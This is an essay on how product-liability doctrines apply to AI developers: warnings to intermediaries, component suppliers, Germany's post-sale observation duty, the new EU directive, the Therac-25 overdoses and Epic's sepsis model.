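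Salomon had described the exact hazard and taught the shop how to remove it, while Special Electric may have said nothing. The shop didn't need to pass the warning on, since it could lubricate the boots or refuse to rent the bindings. A developer could similarly give its deployers a precise description of a fault, a test for it and a workaround.

### The objection to "should have been aware"

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, agreed that Special Electric should lose but dissented from the first part of the test. She objected to letting a supplier say nothing because its buyer should already know about the danger. Warning a direct buyer costs almost nothing, since a supplier can put the warning in the sales contract or on the bag. She worried that each company in a chain would assume the next one should know, and nobody would give a warning.

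The majority borrowed this part of the test from a case about air-conditioning technicians, where a manufacturer didn't have to warn trained people about a hazard that their whole trade knew. Cantil-Sakauye thought the comparison failed because a manufacturer can't find out what every technician remembers from training, while a supplier with one buyer can tell that buyer about the hazard. The majority's best reply is that people learn to ignore warnings when they are warned about things everyone knows. The majority also called the exception narrow.

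For AI, the dissent seems to have the better argument. A developer can usually email its business customers, and they don't already know about a specific fault in one version. Cantil-Sakauye also doubted that suppliers are as cut off from end users as the majority supposed, because information technology may now let them identify and warn the people exposed to their products. This is more plausible for a software company than for an asbestos broker.

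### Parts, raw materials and finished products

A supplier can also argue that it never had a duty to warn the end user. Under the component parts doctrine, the maker of a part is not liable for injuries from the finished product unless the part itself was defective and caused the injury, or the maker took part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. The doctrine exists because a company that sells switches or valves can't follow the development of every product that contains one.

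The bulk supplier doctrine applies the same idea to raw materials. Otherwise a company selling sand or kerosene would have to become an expert on everything its customers make, and investigate manufacturers it doesn't control. In Artiglio v. General Electric (1998), a California appeal court held that a silicone supplier had no duty to warn women about the risks of silicone in breast implants, even though it knew how the implant maker was using its silicone. The California Supreme Court lists four conditions for this protection:

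- the material is not inherently dangerous
- the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer
- manufacturing changes it substantially
- the supplier has only a limited role in creating the finished product

Asbestos fails the first condition, which is why Special Electric had to rely on the sophisticated intermediary doctrine instead.

AI developers will probably find these rules attractive, because a general-purpose model that thousands of companies build on looks a bit like kerosene. The comparison is sometimes fair. If a clinic used a model sold for translating menus to set insulin doses, the mistake would be the clinic's. But if the model itself gets deadlines wrong, the fault is in the component. A developer whose engineers help a customer build its product may also have taken part in the integration, and one of the chatbot lawsuits treats Google as a component maker. It is also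 not obvious that a software firm substantially changes a model by adding instructions and a library of rules. The practical reason for the doctrine is weaker if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer then receives information about how the model is used, while a refinery receives none about its kerosene.

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered claims against five manufacturers of pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly, but the manufacturers often delivered it as bare metal and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer. The companies that had made the asbestos parts were bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune from suit, so the families sued the equipment manufacturers.

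The manufacturers argued that they had no duty to warn about parts they didn't supply. The families had won in the lower court under a much broader rule, under which a manufacturer could be liable whenever it could foresee someone using its product with a dangerous part. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, rejected both positions. The broad rule would make companies imagine every possible combination and would give users too many warnings. But he held that a manufacturer must warn when its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. He reasoned that the maker of the finished product often understands the danger better than the maker of the part, who may know only that the part could go into many different products.

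Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the duty should stay with the company that makes the dangerous part, since it can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He argued that sharing the duty would weaken that company's incentive to warn. He asked whether a company selling hot dog buns would now have to warn about processed meat, and whether a manufacturer could expect the Navy to warn its own sailors. The majority didn't answer the Navy question, which is more or less the question in Webb.

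Suppose a software firm sells an assistant that does nothing until the customer connects a language model of its choice. By Kavanaugh's reasoning, the firm would have to warn about serious dangers it knew the combination posed, even though it didn't supply the model. But he limited the decision to maritime law, and in O'Neil v. Crane (2012) California's highest court had taken a view closer to Gorsuch's. DeVries doesn't excuse the model's developer, because Kavanaugh left open whether the maker of a part must also warn.

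### The same model sold to a bank and to a five-person firm

Suppose a developer sells the same language model to a large bank and a five-person firm. Both use it to explain loan agreements to the public. The developer's tests show that the latest version tends to leave out fees listed in an appendix when the agreement is long, but the developer tells neither customer.

The bank looks like an ideal intermediary. It has specialists who check models, legal duties to its customers, and supervisors. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text they share, applies the same principles to models a bank buys as to those it builds, even though the bank might not receive the code or data behind a model it buys. Sound practice is to understand the vendor's product, have the bank's staff or outsiders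 validate it, and keep checking whether it is accurate and still fit for its purpose, including by comparing its outputs with what happened.

The guidance excludes generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, so it doesn't cover the language model. A bank's own risk management is supposed to decide the controls for anything outside the guidance. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. It is some evidence that a big bank would monitor a traditional credit-scoring model, but much weaker evidence that it would monitor a chat assistant, so the developer of a chat assistant has less reason to leave the checking to the bank.

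Supervisors have started to fill this gap. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that they were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June. On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative systems and to agents, which can take actions themselves, and vendor risk is one of its 16 components. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, but it sets no enforceable standards for banks.

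Separate guidance from 2023 covers banks' dealings with outside suppliers. The agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026 and plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance once the replacement is final. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. That gives the bank a good reason to care about the loan assistant, though the developer would still have to ask whether anyone at the bank is testing it.

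The bank can't learn about the missing fees from any of this. Its specialists know that language models leave things out, just as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous. But they don't know that this version leaves out fees listed in the appendix of a long agreement, and the version they tested last spring may not have done so. A notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help much, since it is equally true of every version and gives nobody a reason to check the appendix.

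The developer could argue that the bank should have found the fault itself. Suppose the fault affects one answer in 2,000 and the bank checks 500 answers before launch. If the errors occur independently, there is about a 78% chance that the sample contains none. Even if it contains one, the reviewer would have to read the whole agreement to notice. The developer would have to prove that the bank should have known, which seems difficult when the developer needed its own tests to find out.

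The small firm is even less likely to know, so the developer fails the first part of the Webb test with both customers. It could fix that by sending both a specific warning, but the difference between them would then matter more. The bank has staff whose job is to read such notices, and it can switch the assistant off and write to the borrowers who used it. The small firm's warning may go to a founder who is busy with a product launch. She may not know how to test for the fault or have contact details for her users, and telling them that the app hid fees could put the company out of business.

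A developer that knows this about the small firm can't reasonably stop at one email. It could ask the firm to confirm that someone has acted, send a test and a workaround as Salomon did, or require a notice inside the app as a condition of using the model. If the missing fees could cause people to lose their homes, the developer might have to block long agreements until it fixes the model.

Size is only a rough guide, though. Five former AI researchers might deal in an hour with a problem that would take a bank's committees a month, and Johns-Manville once had 30,000 employees. The test depends on what the supplier knows, or should know, about the particular buyer. A developer with 50,000 business customers can't interview them all, but it can ask more questions of those whose users could be harmed most.

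## A motorcycle fairing and the duty to observe products after sale

The dispute in Webb was about a warning at the time of sale, because crocidolite was as dangerous when Special Electric sold it as it was ten years later. Other dangers emerge only after a product has been supplied, sometimes because a customer has attached something the maker never saw. A post-sale duty requires the company to warn of such dangers or act on them. German courts have taken this duty further than American courts, and their leading case is about a motorcycle.

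In 1978 a man was riding a Honda GL 1000 "Gold Wing" on the motorway from Nuremberg to Munich, in dry weather, at 140 to 150 km/h. At the end of a slightly downhill bend, the motorcycle began to swerve and hit the central barrier. He died at the scene. Nobody else was involved. Someone had fitted the motorcycle with a fairing, a shell around the handlebars. It reduced the front wheel's grip at high speed. Honda had neither made nor sold the fairing, but the man's parents argued that Honda and its German distributor should still have noticed the danger and warned riders in time.

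The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided the case on 9 December 1986. According to Klinger's summary of the ruling in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht bezüglich Fremdzubehörteilen* (1998), the maker of an accessory is mainly responsible for making sure that the combination is safe. But the danger also came from the motorcycle, so the motorcycle's maker had to watch for it too. According to Schwenzer's *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* (1987), the court placed the same duty on the German distributor because it was the foreign manufacturer's only representative in the country.

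How much a maker has to do depends on the accessory. Brenner (2025), in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, reads the decision roughly as follows:

| Another firm's accessory | Example | What the maker of the main product must do |
|---|---|---|
| The product doesn't work without it | Motorcycle tyres | Test whether the two are compatible, without waiting for an accident |
| The maker has provided holes or brackets for it | Side cases | The same |
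| The maker recommends it | A brand named in the manual | The same |
| Customers generally use it | The handlebar fairing | Observe, and test only if there is a concrete reason |

Even where people could die, the maker has to test only the market leaders' accessories, and in a crowded market it can test a selection.

The court drew partly on the rules for medicines, which require a German drug maker to describe in its leaflet how the drug interacts with other products, including ones it doesn't sell. The car industry disliked the comparison. Hollmann, one of the critics Klinger discusses, argued that no vehicle manufacturer could monitor the whole accessory market and that the ruling shifted liability away from the firms making the accessories. Klinger himself thought "generally use" was too vague, since the court never said how many riders had to fit a fairing before Honda had to monitor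 it. A low threshold leaves the maker unsure what to watch, and a high one lets it ignore deadly combinations that are rare.

### Reading complaints and looking for trouble

The Honda decision extended German law's product observation duty. Schwenzer traces the duty to a 1940 case about a wholesaler who imported taxi parts from the United States and assembled them in Germany. The brakes had a design fault that he couldn't have recognised at first, but customers kept complaining. The court held that once he recognised the danger, he had to do whatever could reasonably be expected of him to avert it.

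In 1981 the Federal Court of Justice went further, in two cases about fungicides that stopped working because the fungus had become resistant. It held that manufacturers of mass-produced goods must watch for harmful properties that nobody knew about at the time of sale, and keep up with science and technology in their field. Like the fungicides, an AI model can go wrong without changing, for example if a city shortens the deadline for a benefit after the model's training ends.

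Passive observation means examining the information that reaches the company anyway, such as complaints and reports from dealers. Active observation means seeking information out, for example by testing current models under extreme loads, reading trade journals, studying competitors' products and asking the motoring association ADAC what its members report. Active observation has to start when the product goes on the market, not after the first accident. Foerste, a scholar whom Klinger cites, would expect even a medium-sized company to subscribe to a Japanese journal and have it translated if Japan led the field.

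Klinger reads the Honda decision as requiring active observation for accessories in general use, whereas Brenner thinks passive observation is enough. For a developer whose customers have connected its model to thousands of tools, passive observation would mean answering the emails it receives, while active observation would require staff to try the tools out.

Proposals in Klinger's survey for how long the duty should last range from one or two years to the product's whole lifespan. Klinger prefers the lifespan plus a few years, because old products wear out and because scientists can take decades to discover a danger, as they did with asbestos.

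A manufacturer that finds signs of danger may have to stop deliveries, change the design, warn dealers or owners, or recall the product. The worse the possible harm, the less evidence it needs before it has to act. Klinger thinks a recall is necessary when a warning would protect the owner but not bystanders. Schwenzer, writing a decade earlier, gave more weight to whether the manufacturer had been at fault from the start. If nobody could have discovered the danger at the time of sale, she thought a warning was enough and that the owner should stop using the product if necessary. Much of this dispute was about who pays for repairs, which matters less when a company can correct every copy of its software with one update.

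### From brackets to open interfaces

Brenner applies the Honda decision to products that connect to other firms' devices and software. If a manufacturer runs its own app store and sets safety standards for the apps, it controls the combination of product and apps and has to design for it. If it opens its product to outsiders without restrictions, as a car maker does with Android Auto or Apple CarPlay, it loses that control and the Honda rules apply.

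An open interface accepts almost anything, so users can't tell from it what the manufacturer has tested, whereas a bracket that fits only one type of case suggests that the manufacturer considered that type. Brenner therefore places most connected products no higher than the general-use category, where the manufacturer must observe them but needn't test them until something points to a problem. For dangerous settings, he adds that the manufacturer must design the product to shield safety-critical functions from faults in the connected product or, if it can't, to block untested connections.

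Other scholars worry that this creates an endless list of duties. Spindler, whom Brenner cites, would let a manufacturer tell users that only approved accessories are safe and that they use any others at their own risk. Brenner replies that the manufacturer chose to open its product to make it more attractive, and can charge more for it. Brenner's reply seems to hold for AI developers too, since the ability to use external tools is much of what their business customers pay for.

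A deployer can also change the model itself. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg list ways to do this, from careful prompting to fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. They argue that the original developer generally shouldn't be liable for risks that come only from the deployer's use, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. They suggest keeping an unmodified copy of the model to help find the source of a fault. If the copy behaves well in standard tests, it is reasonable to blame the deployer's changes.

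That test would work when a customer has trained a model on bad data, but it could miss a danger like the one in the Honda case. Lorenz, a scholar who commented on the decision, pointed out that the Gold Wing wobbled at high speed even without a fairing. In his view, its margin of safety was so small that any accessory was potentially dangerous, and Honda should have told buyers so from the beginning. A motorcycle like that might pass a standard test, and so might a model that is reliable until somebody gives it slightly unusual equipment to control, so a developer would have to measure how close the model came to failing as well as whether it passed.

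### Section 10 and the American reluctance to require monitoring

In the United States, section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes a seller liable for harm to people or property if a reasonable seller would have given a warning after the sale and this one didn't. A reasonable seller would do so when all four of these conditions hold:

- the product carries a substantial risk of harm, and the seller knows this or "reasonably should know" it
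- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk
- a warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

Not every state has adopted section 10, and it covers only warnings. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller generally has to recall a product only if the government orders it to, though a seller that starts a recall voluntarily has to carry it out with reasonable care.

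Under the Restatement's commentary, the words "reasonably should know" create only a narrow duty to look for danger, because constantly monitoring products in use would be too burdensome for most sellers. A seller may have to investigate once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a hidden risk, especially a serious one. Prescription drugs and medical devices are the exception, since courts traditionally expect their makers to keep testing and monitoring. This fits the cases about Aralen and Phenergan, where reports of injuries had been accumulating. American makers of ordinary products such as toasters can therefore usually wait for a sign of trouble before investigating, though German law expects such companies to look for problems without one.

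*Hansen v Honda Motor Co* (1984), a case in the New York Appellate Division, also involved a Honda motorcycle and a part that Honda hadn't made. The rider blamed a defective rear wheel and spokes that he had added himself, long after the motorcycle left the factory. The court quoted the state's rule that a manufacturer isn't liable, in strict liability or negligence, when a later modification substantially alters the product and causes the injury.

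New York's highest court limited that defence in Liriano v. Hobart (1998). A 17-year-old grocery worker lost his right hand and part of his forearm in a Hobart meat grinder after somebody removed its safety guard. The court held that even if removing the guard defeated a claim about the grinder's design, Hobart could still be liable for failing to warn people about using it unguarded. It reasoned that a manufacturer can learn how people use and adapt its products more easily than its customers can. The German duty rests on similar reasoning, although the New York court was not deciding how closely Hobart had to monitor the use of its products.

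### What the new EU directive adds

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, forty years to the day after the Honda decision. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and an injured person sues a company under the national law, not the directive.

The directive imposes strict liability, and courts may presume the defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies therefore have a good reason to look for defects, since they can be liable for ones they didn't know about. The directive doesn't require monitoring, but the AI Act does, and regulators enforce it.

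Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

The biggest change for AI is probably that manufacturers can now be liable for some defects that arise after sale. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that can still update its model therefore can't rely on how safe the model was at launch. The directive doesn't oblige manufacturers to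 provide updates, but they can be liable for harm that an update would have prevented.

If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the makers of both can be liable. Brenner explains that this also depends on control. The maker of the finished product must have connected the component itself, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a company doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand. The German duty is stricter on this point, because a manufacturer that recommends an accessory must test it.

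A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. Product safety law sometimes defines which modifications are substantial. Where it doesn't, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

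Hacker and Holweg want a single test for when a modification makes a company both a new provider under the AI Act and a new manufacturer under the directive. The test would depend partly on how much computing power the modification used and partly on a review of the new risks it introduced. For injuries, the risk review seems much more useful, because connecting a model to a dangerous machine takes almost no computing power.

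The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Neither the directive nor Section 10 would help a resident who lost rent support because the benefits assistant gave the wrong deadline. German tort law generally doesn't compensate for purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

### A language model that doses a swimming pool

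Suppose a developer sells a language model that can send commands to outside tools. The developer has tested the model with search engines and calendars. If a tool doesn't confirm a command within ten seconds, the model sends it again. Repeating the command does no harm when the model is looking up a train.

A company that runs leisure centres connects the model to the controller that adds chlorine to its swimming pools. The developer has never tested this controller, which takes 45 seconds to confirm a dose. The model orders one litre, receives no confirmation, and repeats the order after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. The controller carries out all five orders, and six swimmers go to hospital with damaged lungs. The controller had worked safely for years with human operators, who waited for the confirmation.

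Under the German rules, a lot depends on what the developer had heard before the accident. If nobody had complained, the developer probably didn't breach its duty to observe. It let customers connect its model to almost anything, and few of them use language models to dose swimming pools, so it had no reason to test this controller. The swimmers might have a stronger claim if they argued that the developer should have designed the model not to repeat commands that could be dangerous.

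Suppose that eleven other customers had already complained that the model was ordering office supplies twice. The developer would learn of the complaints through passive observation alone, and it would have to find out why the orders were being duplicated. Once it knew that slow tools were the cause, it would have to consider what else its customers had connected to the model, test the model with slow equipment, and warn customers or correct the fault. If the developer's manual had recommended this chlorine controller, the developer should have tested the two together without waiting for any complaint, and a test with a single dose would have exposed the fault in under a minute.

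An American court would first have to treat the model as a product, which is disputed. Three of the four conditions in section 10 would then be fairly easy to meet. The developer could identify its business customers, those customers could switch off the repeated commands once they knew about them, and sending an email is a small burden compared with the harm of six damaged lungs. The parties would argue over whether the developer should have known of a substantial risk. Eleven duplicate orders for paper look like a nuisance, but if the developer also knew that some customers were using the model to run machinery, the same complaints would give it reasonable grounds to investigate. The developer could try New York's modification defence, though the leisure company had used the connection only for the purpose the developer advertised.

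If the new directive applied, the swimmers wouldn't have to show that the developer knew or should have known anything. A court deciding whether the model was defective has to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Slow tools are common, so the model may well be defective even if nobody at the developer ever thought about swimming pools. The developer could escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge had made the defect impossible to discover, but a test with any slow tool would have revealed it. Because the developer could still update the model, it couldn't defend itself by arguing that the danger arose after the sale.

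The leisure company could have tried the system on an empty pool, so it may be liable for negligence whichever country's law applies. Under the directive it might also become a manufacturer, if connecting the controller was a substantial modification outside the developer's control. The swimmers could then recover the full amount from either company, and the two would have to divide the cost between themselves. But if the controller had been faulty and had poured in five litres when the model's command was for one, the developer would probably not be liable under the directive, because it had only made the connection possible.

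## A radiation machine and a sepsis alarm: what a hospital sees and what the maker sees

American law expects more monitoring from medical device makers than from toaster makers. But the maker isn't there when something goes wrong, and a hospital that sees one strange injury may have nothing to compare it with. In the 1980s, a radiation machine overdosed patients at four hospitals before anyone found a cause. A more recent sepsis alarm had nearly the opposite problem. The maker's figures looked respectable, but researchers at one hospital found that the alarm missed most of their cases.

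### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine could aim electrons at shallow tumours or use X-rays for deeper ones. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because the equipment in its path absorbed so much of it. If that equipment was out of place, the stronger beam could kill the patient. The previous model had separate circuits to prevent this, but in the Therac-25 AECL left much of the job to software.

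*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files. On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, was having radiation after breast cancer surgery when she felt a "red-hot sensation". She told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. Still asked AECL, the machine's maker, whether it could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later the engineers called back and said it couldn't. AECL afterwards told the FDA that nobody had reported the accident to it before March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

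Seven weeks later, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed each time the machine stopped. This was normal practice because the machines often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 such faults on some days. An AECL technician later estimated the Hamilton patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

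This time AECL investigated. It couldn't reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch and changed the design. It then told hospitals that the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. While working on the change, it had written to four American users asking them to check part of the machine by eye before each treatment, but didn't mention that anyone had been hurt.

In December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. The staff ruled out her chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". AECL had known about the Hamilton injury for about seven months. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote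 that the staff had believed the claim about the five orders of magnitude.

The next two accidents happened in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine stopped and showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain, and a reading indicating that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she knew nothing about it until he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

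AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, said they told him AECL knew of no overdoses by a Therac-25. The engineers suggested an electrical problem, but an outside engineering firm found none, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and the patient died three weeks later.

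### The physicist who found the fault

Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After a lot of effort they reproduced the message and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction that the operator began and finished during that time. The screen then showed the corrected prescription although the machine had not fully adjusted to it. Hager had to practise before he could edit fast enough to trigger the fault at will.

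An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce the error. Once Hager explained that the engineer had to type quickly, AECL reproduced it on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads. AECL had the source code and a machine to test, and it later told users that the software had been used for 2,700 hours, but it didn't know how a practised operator typed.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then found the same bug in the older Therac-20. Fuses on his machine blew whenever a new class of students arrived, because students make and correct mistakes in unusual ways. Its protective circuits shut it down before it could hurt anyone, so for years the bug had looked like a nuisance. Borger told the FDA, which told the other users. The blown fuses would have been a useful clue for AECL before the accidents if anyone had connected them with its new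 machine.

In its first warning letter after the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals to stop using the cursor key, remove its cap and tape the switch so that it couldn't work, but didn't explain why. The FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger, and implied that the inconvenience to operators mattered more than disabling the key. A hospital that doesn't know why the key is disabled may well remove the tape when many patients are waiting.

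By then the users had formed their own group. At its first meeting they complained about how little AECL told them, and its representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. Some hospitals had added safety hardware of their own. In January 1987, before AECL had installed its corrections, a second patient at Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The cause was a different bug. The software took a zero in one counter to mean that the machine was set up correctly, but the counter also rolled over to zero periodically. The staff did not conclude that their first patient had received an overdose too until they saw that the new burn had the same stripes as hers a year earlier.

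Pooling would have helped well before that. By February 1986 three hospitals had each seen one injury they couldn't explain. One burn could be an odd reaction to treatment, and Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. Leveson and Turner think three similar incidents should have made the manufacturer and the regulators suspicious, if they knew about all three. If AECL had told Yakima about Hamilton, its staff would have had less reason to suspect a heating pad. If AECL had told Hager in March, he might have kept the machine switched off, and the second Tyler patient might not have received the overdose.

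So only the maker could compare the hospitals' reports, but it used that position to reassure the hospitals. A hospital that relies on its supplier to pool reports must also trust it to admit what they contain.

### What hospitals and makers must now report

A US reporting rule for medical devices took effect in December 1984, before these accidents, but it covered only manufacturers and importers, so the hospitals in Marietta, Yakima and Tyler didn't have to report anything. Leveson and Turner cite a study by Congress's auditors, which found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

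Congress extended the duty to hospitals in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. According to the history in the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2014), hospitals had to start reporting on 28 November 1991. FindLaw reproduces the part of the current regulation that applies to hospitals. The manufacturers' duties are in the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* and in a companion rule on urgent reports, the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*

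| Who reports | What may have happened | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A device contributed to a death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A device contributed to a serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
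| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |

Hospitals also send the FDA an annual summary. The manufacturer has to investigate each event, evaluate its cause and obtain whatever the hospital's report left out, including by contacting the hospital or testing the device. The drug cases implied a similar division of labour, in which the professional reports what happened and the manufacturer finds out why.

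Under these rules, the Marietta hospital would have had to report the burn once its medical staff had information reasonably suggesting that the machine might have contributed to it. AECL would then have had 30 days to tell the FDA, even if it considered the physicist's questions odd. An event also counts if user error or poor design contributed to it, so a company can't dismiss a report by blaming the operator.

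But the rules still depend on somebody suspecting the device, and Yakima's staff suspected a heating pad. The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) also exempt hospitals from reporting malfunctions that hurt nobody, so Borger would have had no duty to report his fuses. Doctors' offices don't have to report anything. When the FDA made electronic reporting compulsory for manufacturers in 2014, it let hospitals continue on paper, partly because they sent so few reports.

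Software that makes predictions fits these rules badly. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose an alarm is specified to catch 70% of cases. When it misses a patient, it may still be meeting that specification, and the nurse who finds the patient very ill has no obvious reason to blame software that gave no alert. The failure becomes visible only when somebody counts the misses and finds that they make up 60% of cases instead of 30%, and a form for reporting single events isn't designed to capture that rate.

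In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports in the FDA's database for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system was not good enough to assess whether those devices were safe and effective.

Some software also falls outside the rules. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude certain programs that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. FDA guidance in 2022 still treated sepsis alarm software as a device, though the agency relaxed its approach to some advisory software in January 2026.

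### An alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It kills many hospital patients, and doctors can treat it much more successfully if they recognise it early. More than half of American hospitals use electronic records software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted that version.

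In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, about 7%.

Researchers often grade such a model by the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. This measure is called the area under the curve, or AUC, and guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported an AUC between 76% and 83%, but at Michigan it was 63%. With an alert threshold inside Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 in total), while raising alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they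 responded only to the first alert for each patient.

The difference came largely from how each side defined the problem. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh didn't think Epic had miscalculated, but he thought it had measured something of little use to a hospital, since an alarm is valuable mainly when doctors haven't yet noticed a patient's sepsis.

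Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. The company said that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher threshold, and that each health system had to set its own. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom the staff might otherwise have missed.

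Those 183 patients are a serious argument for the alarm, although it would have gone off in about 38 hospitalisations for each of them. The argument about thresholds is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it couldn't have caught any of the 1,709 cases the lower one missed. Changing the threshold also wouldn't have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on it.

Later tests of the first version helped explain its poor performance. A study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, summarised in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from sicker patients' other problems. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection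 may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes another Michigan study, which gave the model only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model was then no more accurate than a coin toss, because much of its apparent skill had come from the doctors' own orders.

### The second version, and the trouble with averages

Epic replaced the model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it is also trained on each hospital's own records, whereas the old one applied the same fixed formula everywhere.

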